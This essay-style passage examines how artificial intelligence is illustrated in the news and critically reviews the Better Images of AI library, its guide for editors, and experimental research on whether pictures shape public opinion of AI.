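Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, used a different method and reached a different result. They took news images from the website AItopics and used a neural network to turn each one into a list of numbers. A clustering program then grouped images with similar numbers, and the researchers interpreted the ten resulting groups. According to Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues' summary, robots were the most common type of image and became more common from 2015 to 2019. The method can handle far more images than three human coders can, but the ranking depends on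 how the program divides them. White robots on blue backgrounds may end up in one group because they look so similar, while photographs of people in offices, laboratories and lecture halls may be spread over several.

Counts also disagree because they draw on different sources of images. An image search for "artificial intelligence", like the ones Cave and Dihal ran in 2020, finds pictures labelled with those words. It misses a newspaper's portrait of a computer scientist, which is probably labelled with the scientist's name instead. Stock libraries also tend to leave out pictures of particular researchers or products, because they sell pictures that can go with any article on a subject. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, the Oxford researcher Maggie Mustaklem says journalists use pictures of robots because "That's all that's available". A national newspaper with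 its own photographers has more choice than a small website with a subscription to a stock library.

Mustaklem also complains that stories about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, appear under photographs of robots. In the German sample, only 8% of the later year's articles on generative AI, which includes language models and image generators, had a robot picture. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues thought most of the robot pictures suited their articles, because many of those articles dealt with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. That judgement seems generous, because engineers train robots this way but also programs that play board games, and few real robots look like the humanoids in the pictures.

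The German count leaves out the places where the problem may be worst. The researchers chose papers that political and business leaders read, after an initial look at tabloids and other media turned up few illustrated articles about AI. They did not study company websites, blogs or conference slides. Their count also can't confirm or refute the Royal Society team's remark about the Terminator in the British press. The safest conclusion from all these counts is that robots are a standard way of picturing AI itself and are common in image searches, but that readers of good newspapers mostly see people.

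### Whether pictures change opinions

Even a perfect count would not reveal what the pictures do to readers, as Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge in a preprint of their study. Finding out takes an experiment in which researchers change the picture and keep the text the same. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, came closest to this. In March 2020 they put an experiment into an online survey of 1,936 American adults, a nationally representative sample. Everyone read a short definition of AI. The researchers then assigned each person at random to one of four texts and one of four sets of images, which made 16 combinations:

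- **Texts.** One said that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another warned that it could bring many dangers and even "spell the end of humanity". A third group read both, and a fourth read neither.
- **Images.** One group saw an Amazon Echo Dot speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri. Another saw two friendly personal robots. A third saw film villains, namely a Terminator with the logo of Skynet, and Ultron from the *Avengers* series. The last group saw no images.

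Participants then rated their support for developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI. Bingaman and colleagues reverse-scored the answers about a ban and averaged all three into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support).

They analysed the scores for main effects and for an interaction. The images had no significant main effect, meaning that average scores across all four texts did not differ significantly between people who saw, say, the Terminator and people who saw the Echo Dot. If the images had no effect, differences at least as large as those observed would occur about a quarter of the time (p = .25). With more than 450 people in each image group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points, so any average effect of a single viewing was probably small.

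The texts had a small main effect. People who read the hopeful text scored 2.59, and those who read the frightening one scored 2.41. Neither group differed significantly from people who read no extra text, who scored 2.50.

The researchers did find an interaction between text and image, meaning that the effect of an image depended on the text beside it (p = .01), but it explained only about 1% of the variation in scores. Support was highest (2.70) among people who read the hopeful text and saw the Echo Dot and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among those who read the frightening text and saw the film villains. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that an image reinforces a text when both carry the same message, perhaps because people unfamiliar with AI find the image hard to interpret alone.

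This is plausible, but the half-point gap overstates the effect of the pictures because it compares groups that differed in both text and image. It is also the gap between the highest and lowest of 16 averages, each based on about 120 people. With groups of that size, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 points. The researchers had also posed the interaction as an open question without predicting its pattern, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone bases advice on it.

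The experiment also tested a narrower claim than the one behind the image library. Participants saw the images once, in a questionnaire, while newspaper readers may see similar ones for years. Bingaman and colleagues measured support for AI, not what people thought AI was. A picture of a robot might leave someone's support unchanged and still give them the idea that a chatbot has a body or acts on its own. The library's makers worry mostly about such misunderstandings. The result counts against a popular but weaker version of their argument, that one frightening picture turns people against AI.

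Some recent experiments are larger or more elaborate, but most of these vary words rather than images. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) rewrote articles about language models and recommendation systems in human-like and plainer versions. One passage states that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" in the human-like version, or "the mechanisms behind them" in the plainer one. The analysis included 815 participants, who each read seven or eight pages and passed a comprehension test. The researchers compared participants' views before and after reading on 13 measures, including who is to blame for harm, whether humans might lose control and whether AI will replace doctors. When the results for both technologies were combined, there was evidence on 12 measures that human-like wording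 made little or no difference, and the result on the other was inconclusive.

Hou and colleagues also gave 97 of those participants articles about the dangers of AI, to check that a single reading session could change views at all. Afterwards, these readers saw AI's effect on society as worse and trusted safety testing less. They had no comparison group, so some of the change may come from people guessing what the researchers expected. Even so, views shifted after these articles, whereas the human-like style had little effect, which weakens the case that presentation matters as much as content. Participants had read seven pages attentively, a far larger dose than a glance at an illustration. Pictures may work differently from words, because people take them in faster and remember them easily, but that would have to be tested separately.

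In Germany, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) did find effects of style in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*. Their 862 participants read a news article that described a medical chatbot as warm, as machine-like (precise and objective), or as neither. The machine-like wording raised trust by about half a point on a seven-point scale when the article stressed risks, but not when it stressed progress. This experiment also varied only the wording.

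In a second experiment, 868 people talked to a chatbot. Some used "Kai", which had a human avatar and a warm manner, and others used "InfoBot", which had a picture of a chip and a factual manner. People felt more of a personal connection with Kai but did not trust it more or find it more useful. Because the name, picture and manner changed together, Silva Luna and colleagues can't say how much of the difference was due to the avatar. The avatar also represented a system people were using, and an illustration above an article may affect them quite differently.

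Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, gave 1,150 people in Germany positive or negative newspaper articles about robots that work alongside factory staff. The articles changed how people rated the risks, benefits and value of such robots. All the articles carried the same image, so the difference must have come from the text. *How multimodal narrative and visual representations of human-like service robots shape attitudes* reports that videos and written scenes of human-like service robots moderately reduced people's negative attitudes to robots, rather than making them more afraid. Participants received the videos and text together, so the study can't separate their effects.

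PsyPost describes a recent experiment that varied only the picture. In it, 200 adults looked at computer-generated images of humanoid robots, some with eyes and some with the eyes digitally removed. The eyes affected how much of a mind people saw in the robots. The argument for changing stock images also depends on whether viewers apply such impressions to a chatbot or a credit-scoring program, which is a separate question.

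Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares the library's pictures with conventional ones. Researchers could run one without much difficulty by printing the same article with a picture of a humanoid robot, a picture from Better Images of AI or no picture, and asking readers what the system does, who controls it and who is responsible when it fails. Repeating this with the same readers over several weeks would also address the objection that one glance is too little to have an effect.

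## How Better Images of AI used the research

Better Images of AI opened its library on 14 December 2021, and the organisers presented it as a response to "various research studies" on the bad effects of existing pictures. Price (2021) reprinted their announcement in *New Resource*. The BBC contributed research and artwork, and CFI was the academic partner. The founding supporters included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies concerned with data and AI. The first few pictures covered subjects such as computer vision, language processing and the "click workers" who label data for machine learning.

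The project took much of its reasoning from CFI's research. In July 2022 Chubb and Çetin, two of the project's advisers, drew on Cave, Dihal, Dillon and the Royal Society to make the case for new pictures to an academic audience. The idea also came from outside Cambridge. Dihal and Duarte credit Alexa Steinbrück, Buse Çetin, Merve Hickok and Patricia Gestoso, early members of the collaboration, with laying the groundwork for their guide. AI Myths' *AI = shiny humanoid robots*, from a separate project, has its own typology of bad robot pictures and guidelines for better ones.

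In 2022, the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a British public funder, gave Cambridge a grant for a formal study led by Dihal, with Cave on the team. The library had already launched, so the study could influence which pictures went into it but not the decision to create it. The BBC let staff spend working hours on the project and supplied over a dozen pictures through its partnerships with artists.

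### Asking the people who choose the pictures

During 2022 the team held four online roundtables, inviting up to 20 people to each, and four workshops. Over 100 people from journalism, technology companies, education, policy and the arts took part. At the roundtables they discussed what they wanted from pictures of AI and how they chose them. At the workshops they tried out the 26 pictures then in the library and considered what was missing. Dihal and Duarte turned the results into the guide, which they launched at the Turing Institute on 24 January 2023.

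This is a sensible way to find out what would make an editor use a different picture. Editors know what their deadlines allow and which subjects they can't illustrate, but like everyone else, they have to guess what readers take from a picture. Some participants also had their own interests. The chief executive of an AI company complained at a roundtable that AI is "always scary" in pictures, and a company selling AI would want less frightening ones whether or not the fear was justified.

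The participants may not have been typical even of people who choose pictures. Chubb and Çetin invited readers to join a network "aimed at dismantling dangerous misconceptions and misinformation" about AI, so anyone who saw nothing wrong with pictures of robots had little reason to apply. A researcher from Nigeria had tried to imagine an illustration for a report on African women in AI and could think of nothing "beyond brains and neurons and blue". This is still first-hand evidence that the clichés can limit what somebody can imagine, although it comes from one person who had to produce a picture, not from a reader.

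The project reached some members of the public. At the Manchester Science Festival in 2022, BBC staff asked children to draw AI and collected over a hundred drawings. Dihal and Duarte told their funder that these helped the team understand what shapes children's ideas of AI. But a drawing only shows what a child pictures, not whether the idea came from a news site, a cartoon or a toy.

### Eight things to avoid

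Dihal and Duarte advise against eight elements. They cite a source for half of them.

| Element | Objection | Source cited |
|---|---|---|
| The colour blue | It can seem male, clinical and distant, and nudges people towards acceptance and resignation | Alberto Romele |
| Descending code | It alludes to the *Matrix* films, or looks like a wall of incomprehensible symbols | None |
| The human brain | It suggests that machines can do, or soon will do, anything a brain can | None |
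| Science fiction references | They feed expectations that come from films and games | None |
| White robots | They associate intelligence with being White and deter other people from entering the field | Cave and Dihal |
| White men in suits | They stereotype the people in control and leave out developers, data labellers and miners | None |
| Anthropomorphism | It hides the makers' responsibility by suggesting that AI acts of its own free will | Joanna Bryson |
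| *The Creation of Adam* | It makes AI look mystical and its developers divine | Beth Singler |

The cited works are arguments and interpretations, not tests of how viewers react. Singler, an anthropologist who studies religion and AI, treated the pictures based on Michelangelo's fresco as a case study of religion in talk about AI. This supports the claim that the pictures carry religious meaning, but not that they make anyone feel powerless. Their meaning is also open to dispute. God is on the right in the fresco, and Romele noticed that the robot is on the right in one version on a European Commission website. On that reading, the god would be AI rather than its developer.

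Dihal and Duarte presented the philosopher Romele's hypothesis about blue's effect on people as fact. Romele had taken from a historian of colour the idea that blue is calm and distant, noted that the United Nations and the European Commission use it, and suggested that it dulls viewers' reactions to AI. Romele called the article that proposed this theoretical and analysed only a few pictures. Avoiding blue makes a picture stand out, so it may still be worthwhile for that reason.

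The source on anthropomorphism is a one-page contribution by Bryson, a computer scientist, to an edited volume. The reasoning is plausible: if a machine seems to have decided something for itself, people may forget the company that built it. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, human-like wording did little to change readers' views. This is some evidence against a large effect, though they tested words, not pictures.

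The project doesn't follow the list rigidly, and is right not to, because the elements on it are best read as warnings about lazy choices. Clarote's illustration *Power/Profit*, in the library, shows men in suits around a table, with huge hands controlling the scene. A picture about who profits from AI might well need the suits and the hands. Alina Constantin's *Handmade A.I.*, also in the library, uses what Better Images of AI's *The Journey of Alina Constantin's Art* calls a "deliberately humanoid typeface".

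### The four criteria and a story about medical AI

Dihal and Duarte also give four criteria for choosing a picture. Honesty means showing what the system can do and nothing more. Humanity means showing the people who make and use AI instead of AI as a person. Necessity means checking whether the picture has to show AI at all, and specificity means showing the particular technology or effect the story is about.

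Suppose a hospital is testing a program that marks possible tumours on chest scans for a radiologist to check. An honest picture could show a scan with a marked area, but it would not show a robot with a stethoscope, which is Dihal and Duarte's example of what to avoid. To meet the criterion of humanity, the picture could include the radiologist, the patient or the people who labelled the scans used to train the program. If the story is about waiting times, a photograph of a full waiting room would be better than any picture of AI. A picture that suits this program would be wrong for a chatbot that answers patients' questions, although both count as medical AI.

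In *What to Do with AI Images?*, Scotti (2024) describes a commercial alternative, an AI-generated picture of a nurse on the stock site Shutterstock. The nurse has breasts, a white uniform and a neck full of dark wires, and according to the caption "listens intently to the patient's concerns". The picture fails all the criteria except perhaps necessity.

The criteria can also conflict. If the hospital lets the program clear some scans without a radiologist, a reassuring photograph of a doctor at a screen would meet the humanity criterion but not the honesty one. Honesty should take priority in such cases, because the radiologist's absence may be the most important fact in the story. A journalism professor at one roundtable said that "the human is always in the loop", but that was never true of all AI, and it is less true now that companies let AI agents carry out long tasks without approving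 each step.

A practical problem with specific pictures is that each fits fewer stories. Mustaklem told the Reuters Institute that when she took on a healthcare client, none of the library's pictures worked. This is one client, but the result is unsurprising when a few dozen pictures have to cover all of AI. By comparison, Romele found 27,901 results for "Artificial Intelligence" on Getty Images in December 2021. In an earlier post, *Can AI Visuals Move Away from Blue Brains and Cyborgs?* (2024), Mustaklem praised the library and asked for commercial collections made for particular industries, with AI researchers helping to design them.

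Researchers can get around the shortage by searching for something other than AI. Wageningen University & Research's *How to depict artificial intelligence?* advises them to try keywords from other aspects of their work. Someone writing about AI on farms can search for farms and find thousands of good photographs.

### Whether accuracy is the right standard

Romele, whom Dihal and Duarte cite on the colour blue, doubts that accuracy is the right test for pictures of AI. Writing in 2022, Romele accepts the usual complaint that most stock pictures of AI are unethical if a good picture in science communication must show its subject faithfully. These pictures show human heads turned into digital particles, which nobody has done, and gleaming prosthetic hands that look nothing like real ones. But Romele thinks the conclusion that they are unethical is too obvious to be very interesting.

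Deciding what a faithful picture of AI would show is much harder. A diagram of a neural network shows the technology but leaves out its place in society. A photograph of a drone or a phone shows where people encounter AI, but the AI itself is hidden inside the object. Pictures of hopes and fears, including the clichés, show neither the software nor the device, but they deal with something real, which is what people expect of AI. Romele holds that each kind meets a need the others don't, and that none is inherently better.

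On this view, the clichés are a problem because they discourage argument. Romele borrows from the French philosopher Jacques Rancière the idea that politics depends on what people can see and discuss, and on who gets a say. When Romele searched Getty Images for facial recognition and AI in December 2020, the top result was a businessman calmly using the technology outdoors, with no hint that it is controversial. The top result for war and AI was a cartoonish battlefield with robots, which is also a poor start to a debate. Someone can look at thousands of such pictures without having to think about AI, and Romele expects them to grow more numb to it over time.

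Romele prefers pictures that make people think without telling them what to conclude. One example is *Black Box*, an artwork by Fabien Zocco in which black cubes move slowly across the floor for no apparent reason. It conveys what it is like to deal with a system that nobody can see into, though it doesn't explain machine learning.

Romele is right that accuracy isn't enough. One picture in the library is a microscope photograph of a graphics chip that looks like a city from the air. It is accurate but doesn't show what AI does. But Romele's alternative is difficult to apply. Romele didn't test the claimed numbing effect on viewers, and a busy editor can check whether a story involves a robot much more easily than whether a picture provokes thought.

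Better Images of AI does not appear to have published a direct reply. Scotti extends Romele's argument to trust. In her view, presenting a technology transparently isn't enough to make people trust it. Trust has to develop in public, partly through people learning to look at pictures critically. Her account of how trust works is reasonable, but encouraging it is a doubtful goal for pictures of AI in general, since some systems don't deserve trust.

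The project's own artists have also found it hard to depict diversity accurately. CFI wanted seven pictures showing the diversity of Cambridge's teaching about AI, and the university's Diversity Fund paid for them. The artist, Barakat (2025), writes in *Hanna Barakat's image collection & the paradoxes of depicting diversity* that adding a range of skin tones and a wheelchair to a classroom scene treats people as tokens, and that few pictures from the history of British computing show people of colour. Many archive pictures also come from collections with imperial origins or lack an open licence.

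Barakat made collages about people whose work the usual histories leave out. In one, a woman's shadow falls across a man changing a cable on a wartime codebreaking machine, as a reminder of the women who worked at Bletchley Park. Aisha Sobey, who ran the commission, said "we didn't solve that" about the challenge of showing difference ethically in these pictures, and added that Cambridge itself needs more diverse people. If an institution isn't diverse, a picture that shows it as diverse makes it look better than it is. Dihal and Duarte ask for pictures that are both accurate and representative, but offer no rule for cases where a picture can't be both.

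### How the statements about AI have aged

What counts as accurate also depends on the date. In January 2023, Dihal and Duarte wrote that AI technologies are "highly specialised", that AI "does not 'think'", and that pictures of pensive robots encourage the unrealistic idea that human-like intelligence will arrive soon. In 2018, the Royal Society team had written that such intelligence was decades or centuries away, if it was possible at all.

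The leading AI systems of 2026 write letters, software and mathematical proofs, so "highly specialised" no longer describes them, though it was a fair description of most AI in 2018, when a program that read scans could not also translate a letter. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) discusses the AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released on 23 November. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. It means that computing the permanent, a quantity defined for a square table of numbers, takes a number of additions and multiplications that outgrows every fixed power of the table's size. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since the late 1970s. The program Lean can check versions of both proofs.

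"Centuries" now looks badly wrong, and even "decades" looks too long for much intellectual work, though a proof doesn't make a machine human-like in every respect. Whether AI thinks is a separate question. Dihal and Duarte say it doesn't, because it is "a programme executing algorithms". That description is true, but it settles the question only if no such program could think, which philosophers have disputed since Alan Turing. An editor can leave the question open, but shouldn't infer from "does not think" that the systems can't do difficult intellectual work.

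The pictures Dihal and Duarte criticise include robots "tackling difficult maths problems on a blackboard". In 2023 both the maths and the robot were misleading. By the end of 2026 AI was doing such maths, so only the robot and the blackboard were misleading. The advice against these pictures still holds, although one of the original reasons for it no longer applies.

Much of the guide also doesn't depend on any forecast about AI, including its advice to show the particular technology and to leave AI out of pictures that don't need it. A language model has no body, however clever it becomes, so a humanoid robot is still the wrong illustration for it. Companies remain responsible for what their systems do, even if the systems act more independently than they did in 2023.

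The advice against using images of brains has aged less well, because it rests mainly on the claim that machines can't do what brains do and won't soon. Such images are still a cliché and a poor guide to how the software works. Dihal and Duarte's statement that science fiction has shaped expectations of AI more than any existing technology has also needs revising, at least for the United States, where Pew found in 2026 that people most often think of chatbots first. And several companies now build humanoid robots, so a photograph of one accurately illustrates a story about them.

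The criterion of honesty still applies, but the modest picture is no longer always the more honest one. Dihal and Duarte worried about pictures that exaggerate what AI can do. A picture of AI as a simple tool for sorting data may have been a useful correction in 2021, but above a story about VP ≠ VNP it would mislead readers by understating what AI can do.

### Who uses the pictures

The library held 36 pictures by early 2023. In November of that year the team released another 30, one a day. AI4Media, an EU-funded research consortium, paid for three artists, and the collaboration with the BBC brought in money for an artist collective. The team used the guide to brief the artists, so the roundtables influenced new pictures.

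Dihal and Duarte told their funder that *Time*, *The Independent* and *The Washington Post* regularly use the library, and that Deutsche Welle and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have used the newer pictures. They also reported individual cases, which are better evidence of influence. The Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that supports journalism, replaced a human-like picture of AI because of the guide. A House of Lords staff member showed the guide to a colleague who had just made an animation about autonomous weapons. She said it would have helped, but had come too late.

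The largest figure in the grant record is 261,000. Dihal and Duarte describe it in one place as the number of Google News results for "better images of AI" in March 2024, and say that every result displays at least one of the pictures. Elsewhere the same number appears as an estimate of total "uses". The search makes some sense, because the licence requires a credit that includes the project's name. But Google's totals are rough estimates that can count copies of one article many times, and nobody could have opened 261,000 pages to check for a picture. If the figure were right, news sites would have used the library more than 300 times a day since its launch, although it had fewer than 40 pictures for most of that period.

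Even a correct total would not show whether the clichés were becoming less common. Finding out would require sampling articles about AI, as the German researchers did, and recording how many use a picture from the library. The grant record is more positive than the project's own blog, where Better Images of AI admits that the same stock pictures appear "over and over again", partly because journalists need them quickly. Vrabič Dežman (2025), who supports the library, adds in *Images of AI* that algorithms help keep familiar and sensational pictures dominant.

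Duarte told Wodecki, in *AI's image problem*, that some larger outlets have "got the memo" and commission good pictures of their own. A count of the library's pictures wouldn't include these commissions, so the project may have had more influence than its figures can show. The outlets may also have changed their pictures simply because art editors got bored with robots.

Duarte says that smaller publishers, such as bloggers and YouTubers, use image generators, which bring back the old clichés and make them worse, though "you might get an orange robot as well as a white robot". The generators were trained on the pictures that the project wants to replace, and artists making pictures one at a time can't match their volume. When a journalist at the Reuters Institute asked ChatGPT for a picture of recent developments in AI, it produced a futuristic city full of robots and blue screens. Duarte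 also says that creators who lacked official pictures of Gemini, Google's AI model, generated robots to represent it, and that these spread so widely that even professionals took them for Google's own.

Teaching people to make their own pictures might help more. At the end of 2024, the design community AIxDESIGN and the Netherlands Institute for Sound & Vision released the Archival Images of AI playbook, with Better Images of AI as adviser. *Playbook released with guidance on creating images of AI* (Smith, 2025) describes it as a 38-page guide to turning old photographs and drawings from open archives into pictures of AI. This method addresses the shortage of specific pictures and gives people sources that predate the blue robots. But it doesn't save time, and an editor on a deadline will probably still find an image generator more convenient.

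The library was still running in 2026, but We and AI has moved on to broader campaigns. We and AI's *To increase public power in AI decision making* lists the library alongside a planned database of metaphors for AI, a review of the harms of chatbots, and the AI Resist List, which collects examples of people refusing or reclaiming the technology. The AI Resist List is closer to Romele's wish for public disagreement than to the guide's goal of accuracy. It may also make some editors who want neutral illustrations wary of getting them from an organisation that campaigns against the way companies are developing AI.
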